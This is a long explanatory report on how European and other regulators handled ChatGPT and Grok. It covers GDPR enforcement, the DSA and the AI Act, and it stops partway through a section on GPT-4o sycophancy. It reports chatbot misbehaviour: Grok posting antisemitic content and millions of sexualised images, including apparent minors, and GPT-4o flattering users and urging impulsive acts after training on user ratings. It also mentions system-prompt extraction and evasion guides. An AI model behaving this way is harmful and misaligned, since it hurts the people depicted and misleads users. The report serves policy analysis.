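On March 30, 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy. With no AI law to enforce, the authority, known as the Garante, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that gives people rights over information about them and lets national authorities halt its use.

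### Why Italy suspended ChatGPT

The investigation began after a software fault on March 20 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The fault may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. OpenAI later said that 440 of those possibly affected were in Italy.

The order covered more than the leak. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on them. ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes inaccurate. Nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

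The third finding directly concerned the model's answers. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a company may break the law if its chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person. This gave a privacy regulator limited power over a model's answers, because a slanted answer about taxation, for example, contains no personal data.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on April 5. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures, seven of them due by April 30. ChatGPT could return once OpenAI had carried out those seven, while the investigation continued.

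### What OpenAI changed in four weeks

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, two days before the deadline, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). The table lists the seven urgent demands (two are combined) with the responses OpenAI reported that day. The responses are from the Garante's later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

| The Garante's demand | OpenAI's response by April 28, 2023 |
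|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data, including data about people who don't use ChatGPT | A new privacy policy and help page |
| Show this notice before registration | Links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and a window for returning users |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | Online forms |
| Stop citing the user's contract as the legal basis for training | A claim of "legitimate interest", which requires no consent |
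| Keep out minors, judging by the age they declare | A block on under-13s; users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm a parent's consent |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or delete the data if correction is impossible | Requests accepted by email or form; research on correction continued |

The first five rows concern the product around the model. Four weeks was enough because OpenAI could write a notice, add a form or change the sign-up page without changing the model. The Garante let the service return even though the age check relied on users to state their age truthfully and was looser than the order, which would have excluded everyone who declared an age under 18.

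The right to object had a limited effect on the model. Users who opted out kept their future conversations out of training but went on talking to the same model. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* noted at the time that it was unclear whether OpenAI would delete personal data it had already used.

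Only the last row concerned the model's answers, and for those OpenAI could offer little more than a way to complain. By November 2023, OpenAI had told the Garante that it corrected errors where possible, for example through fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT wrongly says that an accountant in Bologna went to prison, withholding her information stops the false claim, but it also stops ChatGPT from giving true information about her. The model remains just as likely to invent a conviction for someone else, who then has to discover it and file another request.

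The Garante credited OpenAI with some measures to reduce the effects of inaccurate answers. OpenAI also cited a November 2023 study in which its models made things up less often than those of its main rivals. That study ranked products against each other, so it cannot show whether the suspension made ChatGPT more accurate.

The age checks did become stricter. In September 2023 OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to verify the ages of users in Italy. After a short trial, users could let software estimate their age from a selfie, scan an identity document, or authorise a tiny card payment. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the person had passed. OpenAI said the selfie method had an error of 1.79 years, which is accurate enough to tell a nine-year-old from an adult but not a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

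### The fine and the judgment in Rome

The Garante finished its investigation on November 2, 2024. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The authority found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to it, had not identified a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT, had given people inadequate notice, and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI had also mishandled an earlier information campaign, one of the nine measures of 2023, by placing newspaper advertisements without first agreeing their content with the Garante.

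The Garante did not rule on the charge about false answers, which was the charge aimed most directly at the model's behaviour. The reason was the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, under which the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was recognised as its EU establishment on February 15, 2024. The Garante reasoned that ChatGPT was still producing false statements on that date, so the breach was continuing and belonged to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Garante kept the breaches it considered finished.

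The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, holding that the rest of the case should have gone to Ireland too. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante lacked jurisdiction. According to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an account by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Garante had lawfully opened formal proceedings in January 2024 but had not reached a decision when OpenAI's Irish base gained recognition. The court held that from that moment the Irish authority had jurisdiction over every pending charge, including those about breaches that had already ended.

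The central dispute was over how to read an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. According to the opinion, the questions it covers arise "mainly" with continuing breaches. The Garante took this to exclude finished breaches, while the court took it to mean only that continuing ones are the most common case. The court also objected that the Garante's approach would make judges examine the nature of a breach before they knew who had the power to rule on it. The court accepted that the question was new and split the legal costs.

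The judgment does not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches. The court did not rule on the legal basis for training, the notices or the age checks, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up these issues. The law firm also says that how quickly a company gains recognition in a member state can determine who regulates it. A company already under investigation in one country may be able to move the case to another if it does so before the decision.

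### Why the early changes still matter

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe covering the period of ChatGPT's launch. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also investigated, but none had issued a final decision by March 2026.

But OpenAI had changed the product 18 months before the fine, and the judgment annulled only the November 2024 decision. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe. OpenAI was under pressure because it had lost access to a large country and could regain it only by meeting the Garante's terms.

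The Cross-Border Data Forum overstates the case when it argues that none of this would have happened voluntarily. OpenAI told the Garante that users had from the start been able to object to training through its support staff, and that it had offered an online form since February 2023, the month before the suspension. But the suspension added deadlines, an age check and a clear explanation for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data had helped to train it.

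Ireland's authority had a comparable success without a fine. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train language models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta resumed the plans almost a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

After the Rome judgment, a national authority outside Ireland that wanted to suspend ChatGPT would probably have to use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which allows provisional measures to protect people's rights. This may still work for a data leak or a missing age check, where the danger is obvious and the company can act within weeks, but it is much less suited to a political bias that develops gradually in a chatbot's answers.

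### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, a law governing online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. This tier is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" because it can search the web to answer a question. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to come under these rules, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

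OpenAI must now assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, meaning harms that arise from its design and scale. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists illegal content and negative effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Article 34 of the Act adds civic discourse and counts media pluralism among the fundamental rights. OpenAI must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It can reduce a risk by changing the service's design or algorithms.

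The Commission gives OpenAI four months to comply and states the deadline as "by January 2027", while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives it as the end of December 2026. An independent auditor must then check compliance every year. OpenAI pays for the audit, as Meta paid Guidehouse and employers pay in New York. Here, though, the regulator can also investigate directly and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

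The public may not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until 2028, because the Act lets a company publish it up to three months after receiving the auditor's report. Researchers who pass an official vetting can request internal data earlier, but PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received only eight such applications by the end of 2025, and that applicants had withdrawn six of them.

Enforcement is slow too. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. The Act sets no deadline for such cases, including the one the Commission opened in January 2026 on X's chatbot Grok. A decision that takes two years could well concern a version of a chatbot that is no longer in use.

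It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and the 159.1 million figure includes only people who use the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the Commission does not appear to have separated the functions. They point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. OpenAI could cite that precedent to argue that ordinary chat falls outside the rules. But Article 34 also covers risks from a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one.

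### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, distinguishes models from the systems that companies build on them. The language model behind ChatGPT is a general-purpose model, and ChatGPT, with its interface and filters, is a system. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) sets out the duties of model developers under the Act. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

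The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, The Next Web reported that month. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through the model's programming interface or, if necessary, its source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the Act. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

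On paper, the Commission's powers go much further than those in the American cases. It can require white-box access to a model and then order a correction to it, whereas Guidehouse could only recalculate Meta's figures and New York's auditors depend on vendors for their data.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. Developers must monitor how these systems perform after sale. A developer with reason to think a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Deployers must watch for problems and report serious incidents. A vendor that learned of illegal bias in its hiring tool would have to fix it, which New York's law does not require.

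These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already come under EU safety law. Until the duties apply, European job applicants must rely mainly on older anti-discrimination laws and the GDPR.

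### A chatbot that leans one way

In a hypothetical case, tens of millions of Europeans ask a chatbot about immigration. Each answer is accurate and legal, but the chatbot usually puts the case for more immigration first and gives it an extra paragraph. Most users don't notice, but an auditor finds the pattern by asking paired questions, one from each side of the debate.

Kuenzler and Schmid call this communication bias, which occurs when a model's output systematically favours certain social, cultural or political perspectives. They distinguish it from data bias, which comes from unrepresentative training data and is one possible cause. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, can worsen the effect on users.

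The AI Act gives a regulator little basis for acting on ChatGPT's political lean. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it about politics. The high-risk category does include systems intended to influence how people vote, but nobody intended this lean, so the strict rules on training data and correction do not apply. The rules for general-purpose models do apply, but the summary of training data they require would not show which way the answers lean.

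The Commission could still order a change if it treated the lean as a systemic risk. The Act's preamble mentions negative effects on democratic processes, so this is possible. But the Act defines systemic risk in terms of a model's most advanced capabilities and significant effects across the EU. An extra paragraph in answers about immigration may be too minor to qualify, even if millions of people read it.

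The Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing a chatbot's political lean, because Article 34 covers negative effects on civic discourse and elections even when the content is neither false nor illegal. If the chatbot were ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to look for such effects and reduce any it found, perhaps with a new system prompt or more training. But OpenAI makes the first assessment itself, and the Act sets no threshold above which a lean counts as a risk. OpenAI could therefore report a modest lean and call it acceptable, whereas Meta had to keep most housing ads within a variance of 10%.

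Kuenzler and Schmid argue that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act address communication bias only as a by-product of rules written for other purposes. The AI Act's strongest checks come before release, and later corrections are mostly up to the developer. They see the Digital Services Act as a law about moderating content, and when bias is spread across thousands of lawful answers, a moderator has nothing to remove. The EU can ban a product with a clearly defined output, as it has done with "nudification" apps since December 2, 2026, but nobody can define communication bias that clearly.

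The paper is probably right about what the lawmakers had in mind, but a law can cover a harm that its drafters did not foresee. Part of the paper's argument is also out of date. In 2025 it predicted that most generative AI products would not qualify for the top tier of the Digital Services Act, but ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, now does.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue for reading the risk duties broadly. The Act's preamble describes the way algorithms amplify and curate information as a source of systemic risk, and ChatGPT curates when it selects, ranks and cites sources. They want OpenAI's assessment to cover everything that shapes an answer, from training data to the ranking of results. On media pluralism, the assessment would also consider which publishers ChatGPT cites and which it leaves out.

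This reading is convincing for answers that draw on a web search, since choosing five articles out of thousands is what search engines do. OpenAI has a better argument for excluding answers that the model writes from training alone. But the two kinds of answer are hard to separate in practice. If the same model writes both, a slant in one will probably appear in the other, and an auditor could hardly explain slanted search answers without examining the model.

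A broad reading is also dangerous, and Kuenzler and Schmid take that danger seriously. Terms such as "civic discourse" are vague, the Commission is a political body, and governments have used public safety to justify restrictions on speech. The Commission would be doing something similar if it told OpenAI how much space to give each side of the immigration debate. It could avoid most of this danger by regulating how OpenAI tests ChatGPT rather than what ChatGPT says. OpenAI would have to ask ChatGPT paired questions on disputed topics, publish the differences between the answers and explain the large ones, and the Commission would not need to take a position on immigration.

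Kuenzler and Schmid prefer to see more competition between AI companies and to give users a say in how developers design and train their models. Competition would limit the influence of any single slant. But users cannot leave a chatbot over a slant they have not noticed, and those who do notice may choose a chatbot that agrees with them, which would create the echo chambers the paper warns about. The paper also reports that most existing models lean liberal, so more chatbots would not necessarily offer a wider range of views. Kuenzler and Schmid accept that competition is not the same as removing bias.

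Outside researchers could test ChatGPT for bias without waiting for the Commission to decide how far its powers extend. AlgorithmWatch is already using its right to request data to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Once OpenAI's new duties apply, vetted researchers could request data on which outlets ChatGPT cites most often on immigration, and how that changes after an update. Unvetted researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Because users' conversations are private, these researchers would have to write their own questions and collect the answers.

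## Grok, whose owner changed its behaviour faster than regulators could respond

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. People use it through its own app and website, and in public on Musk's social network X, where Grok's account replies to anyone who tags it. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired X in March 2025 and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk therefore controls Grok's developer, its deployer and the network that spreads its answers, and he can have a line of its system prompt changed overnight.

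On July 10, 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk, Grok's owner, apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low fertility as the biggest threat instead.

### Edits to Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users who got Grok to reveal its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and the company removed the instruction.

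On May 14, Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, require review of employees' changes to them, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

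The published prompts gave outsiders a dated record of edits, which they lack for most chatbots. On July 6, two days after Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly, two new instructions appeared in the record. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

On July 8, Grok's account praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and implied that people with Jewish surnames tend to be behind hatred of white people. The same day, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, began deleting posts and stopped the account from replying in text.

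xAI apologised on July 12 and gave a different cause. It said that an update on the night of July 7 had brought old code back into use for 16 hours, and that this code contained instructions of its own. By removing instructions and watching what changed, the company identified three lines as responsible. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users, and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

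xAI's explanation is plausible, since a model told to match the tone of a hateful thread may well do so. But the historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared exchanges, Grok introduced the antisemitism with no bigoted post before it. The three lines that xAI later blamed also appear to have been missing from the prompt on GitHub, so anyone checking the public record would have seen the July 6 edit but not those lines.

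To measure the effect of the published edits, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions, written by the survey organisation NORC, under successive versions of the prompt. By July 11 the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. So a few sentences of instructions could shift many answers at once, though not always in the direction Musk wanted. The test could not capture any instructions that xAI had left unpublished.

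Some of Grok's leanings arose without explicit instructions. Grok 4, released on July 9, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before giving an opinion on a disputed subject. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its developer and was aligning its answers with the company's views. On July 15, xAI said it had changed the prompt to instruct Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

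Governments had little time to respond to the July posts. On July 9 a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked over posts insulting President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission. By then xAI had already removed the line from Grok's system prompt and silenced the account. On July 14 the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

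### How many sexualised images Grok produced

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Users needed only a picture and a few words. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reports that by January 2 the images included minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating xAI's rules.

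Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had posted appeared on January 22. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images that Grok's account had posted over nine days, and classified at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, as sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI software to help classify a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. About 65% were sexualised, which implies a total of three million, or about 190 a minute. CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days.

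The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the real total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the finding, because 23,000 is a midpoint and CCDH's category was broader than the legal one. However, both studies counted only what Grok's account posted publicly, so they missed anything people made privately in the app.

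Vergnolle attributes the episode to weak safeguards. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Rivals already had safeguards against such requests. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google refuse prompts for nude images of a person, but that users can get around the refusals.

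### What X restricted, and what still got through

X first responded by warning users, at the start of January, that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 7, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes, including some of minors.

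The table sets X's changes beside the official responses, including those of Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

| January 2026 | What X changed | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | Warned users against illegal prompts | France called the images "clearly illegal" |
| 5–8 | Nothing announced | Ofcom contacted X; the European Commission ordered it to keep its records on Grok |
| 9 | Limited image-making by Grok's account to paying users | Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores |
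| 10–12 | Nothing announced | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Ofcom opened an investigation |
| 14 | Barred Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing | California's attorney general opened an investigation |
| 26 | Nothing announced | The Commission opened formal proceedings |

The January 9 restriction greatly reduced the number of public images by limiting who could make them. But paying subscribers kept the feature, and The Verge found that everyone else could still use it in the Grok tab on X and in the separate app.

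The January 14 restriction applied to paying users too. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images are illegal. Both measures applied only to Grok on X, so users could still avoid them by using the separate Grok app.

Nine Reuters reporters tested the result by giving Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions, in some cases saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. Rival chatbots refused the same or similar requests. The drop in Grok's compliance could easily be due to chance with so few requests, but Reuters also found that Grok's public account was producing far fewer images than before.

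Later checks found the problem reduced but not solved. NBC News found in April that Grok still made such images, though less often, according to Vikhyat's *Apple told Grok to fix deepfake issues or risk App Store removal*. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. Wired's finding shows that xAI was still hosting the images, but not how often Grok made new ones when asked.

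### National blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines later that week. A block requires no proof that a company breached its duties and no agreement on how the company should fix its product. All three countries had restored access by early February, after the company behind Grok promised better safeguards.

These blocks gave governments a quick way to make the company negotiate, much as Italy's suspension of ChatGPT had done. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX warned investors of "loss of access to certain markets" and said this had already happened.

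### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom moved quickly at first. It contacted X on January 5 and a week later opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers or payment companies withdraw, or to block the site in the UK.

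On January 15 Ofcom welcomed X's new restrictions but continued its investigation to find out what had gone wrong and how X was fixing it. On February 3 Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Act covers X, where users share content, but does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom could therefore pursue the public posts, but its case did not cover private use of the same model.

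Ofcom also planned its own tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) describes an audit in February and March, in which Ofcom's researchers used accounts and devices it controlled. This was a black-box audit, but Ofcom carried it out itself, without relying on the company's figures or an auditor the company paid.

Ofcom's latest update, from October 14, contains no finding about Grok. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without a verified adult age could still see age-restricted pornography on X under specific conditions, and X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then dropped the parts of the case about children's access to harmful content so it could concentrate on illegal content. It did not decide whether X had broken its duties on children's access. Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional notice, which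 would set out its case against X, and it aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

The fix to the age checks is good evidence that a regulator with formal powers can get a change without a fine. But Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led it to investigate.

Ofcom was also monitoring how X handled illegal hate and terrorist posts. It received the first of X's quarterly reports by October, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom remained concerned even though X was responding faster. The quarterly reports concern how X deals with users' complaints about posts, not how xAI instructs Grok.

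### The European Commission's proceedings

The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on January 26, 12 days after X announced its second restriction. It is asking whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, as the Act requires of very large platforms. It is also asking whether X sent a risk report before introducing features with a critical impact on its risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

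Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in any of X's three annual risk reports. One report described child sexual abuse material as a highly adversarial area, but still called its spread a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it in the reports. This argument is strong for the Grok account, which posts on X under X's rules. It is harder to apply to the separate Grok app, for the same reason that it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the Act covers.

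The Commission can impose temporary measures if X makes no significant changes, or accept binding commitments from the company (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission has not reached a decision after more than ten months. Its January order requires X to keep internal records about Grok until at least the end of 2026 (Brussels Signal, 2026, *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral*). Those records could show who knew about the images, and when, even though the product has since changed.

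An earlier case suggests how long this may take. In December 2025, two years after opening an investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading blue ticks, poor advertising records and restrictions on researchers' access to data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan for complying in July 2026. X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the 2025 decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X in that case. Any penalty over Grok would probably meet similar resistance.

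### The EU ban on nudification tools

The AI Act's new ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit acts, without their explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

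The ban covers apps built for undressing people, and Köver explains that it also covers general image generators and chatbots that lack adequate technical safeguards. xAI could therefore break the law if Grok's filters were too weak, even if it never advertised Grok for this purpose. The standard for adequate safeguards is still unsettled, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

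Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. Her criticism of the delay is fair, but the ban fills a gap. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to show that a very large platform mishandled a risk, but under the ban a regulator can act against the tool itself, including a separate app or website. The regulator can also test the safeguards by submitting photographs of volunteers.

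National authorities and the Commission's AI Office are responsible for enforcing the EU ban on AI nudification tools, but enforcement has started unevenly. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU.

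The Commission is also pressing the companies that help people find these tools. It has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Under the new rules, anyone who removes the safeguards from a downloadable model becomes responsible for the altered version, but regulators can enforce this only if they can find that person.

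### What moved the company

Too much happened between January 5 and 14 to attribute X's second restriction to one cause. It followed two national blocks, a British investigation, criticism from several governments and two weeks of bad publicity. X blocked some images only where they were illegal, which suggests that national law influenced its decision.

The clearest evidence of outside pressure on Grok concerns Apple. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found X and Grok in violation of its App Store rules and privately threatened removal. xAI submitted an updated version of Grok, which Apple rejected as inadequate. Apple approved a later version after further changes, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple rejected a fix and got a better one within weeks, which no regulator is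 known to have done with Grok.

Apple could do this because it controls access to the iPhone and does not have to prove its case in court first, which also makes it a poor substitute for a regulator. The public learned of the threat only in April, through a letter to US senators that NBC News had obtained, and nobody outside the companies could examine Apple's test. The images that Grok could still produce suggest the test was not very demanding. The senators also played a part through their own letter, described in *Wyden, Markey, and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* from Senator Wyden's office, which argued that ignoring X's behaviour would make a mockery of the stores' own rules.

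Little evidence suggests that advertisers drove the changes. Publicity probably helped bring them about, though X may sometimes have welcomed it. French prosecutors are examining an allegation that people at X used the controversy over Grok to raise the company's value.

The financial cost of the episode emerged more slowly, through lawsuits. In its filing for a stock market listing, SpaceX named Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as a risk and reported reserving more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). In August the company estimated probable litigation costs at more than $350 million, MLex reported. That sum covers privacy and copyright disputes as well as the images, but it is already more than twice the EU's 2025 fine.

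### X's position and the free-speech objection

X says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and places much of the responsibility on users who write the prompts. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He said Grok refuses illegal requests and follows the law of each country. xAI often answered reporters' questions about the images with an automatic reply accusing the traditional media of lying.

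His denial covers only nudity, whereas CCDH counted sexualised images, which include children in underwear or transparent clothing. Blaming users is partly fair, since they chose the photographs and wrote the requests. But unlike a company selling photo-editing software, xAI received every request on its own servers and could have refused it. Grok's account then published the result.

Musk also accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship. French police searched X's Paris offices on February 3, and the company called the investigation political and a danger to free speech. The investigation had begun in 2025 with X's algorithm and user data, and prosecutors later widened it to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial by Grok. Musk ignored a summons to answer questions in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP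 Says* (2026).

The free-speech objection is weak when applied to the images. A ban on digitally undressing real people without their consent does not restrict any opinion, and it leaves adults free to make sexual pictures of themselves. Some cases are difficult, such as a bikini picture or a satirical image of a politician, but they do not account for millions of images.

The objection is much stronger against official control of Grok's politics. Holocaust denial is a crime in France and legal in the United States, so a company can at least find out where its chatbot must not produce it. No such law covers an answer that names low fertility instead of misinformation as the main threat to civilisation. The July 6 instruction to allow politically incorrect but well-substantiated claims was lawful too, and some people would defend it as a correction to a chatbot that relied too heavily on newspapers.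 Ordering xAI to reverse it would raise the same objection as telling OpenAI how much space to give each side of the immigration debate.

In January the European Commission extended its older case on X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see, to cover X's move to a system based on Grok. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the new system relies on machine-learning predictions instead of hand-written features. If those predictions favour one political side, Grok could influence what people read on X even if they never ask it a question.

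A regulator could address secret changes without deciding which answers Grok should give. It could require xAI to publish every instruction that reaches Grok, including those in older code, with the date of each edit and the name of the manager who approved it. Researchers could then ask Grok the same political questions after every change, as The New York Times did. An inspector would still need access to xAI's servers to confirm that the published prompt was the one in use, because the two apparently differed in July 2025.

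## Flattery and emotional dependence in chatbots

Several of Grok's outbursts in 2025 followed edits to its instructions, but ChatGPT's problems that April came from a change in its training. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

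OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before any regulator acted. Officials took up the subject that summer, after families linked several deaths to chatbots.

### How user ratings produced flattery

In the preference training for each update, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

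OpenAI has not published its weights, but an invented example shows what such a signal can do. A woman tells the chatbot that she is quitting her job today to sell her paintings. One answer congratulates her on her courage, and another asks how long her savings would last. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, then:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × score from the other signals + *w* × score from user ratings

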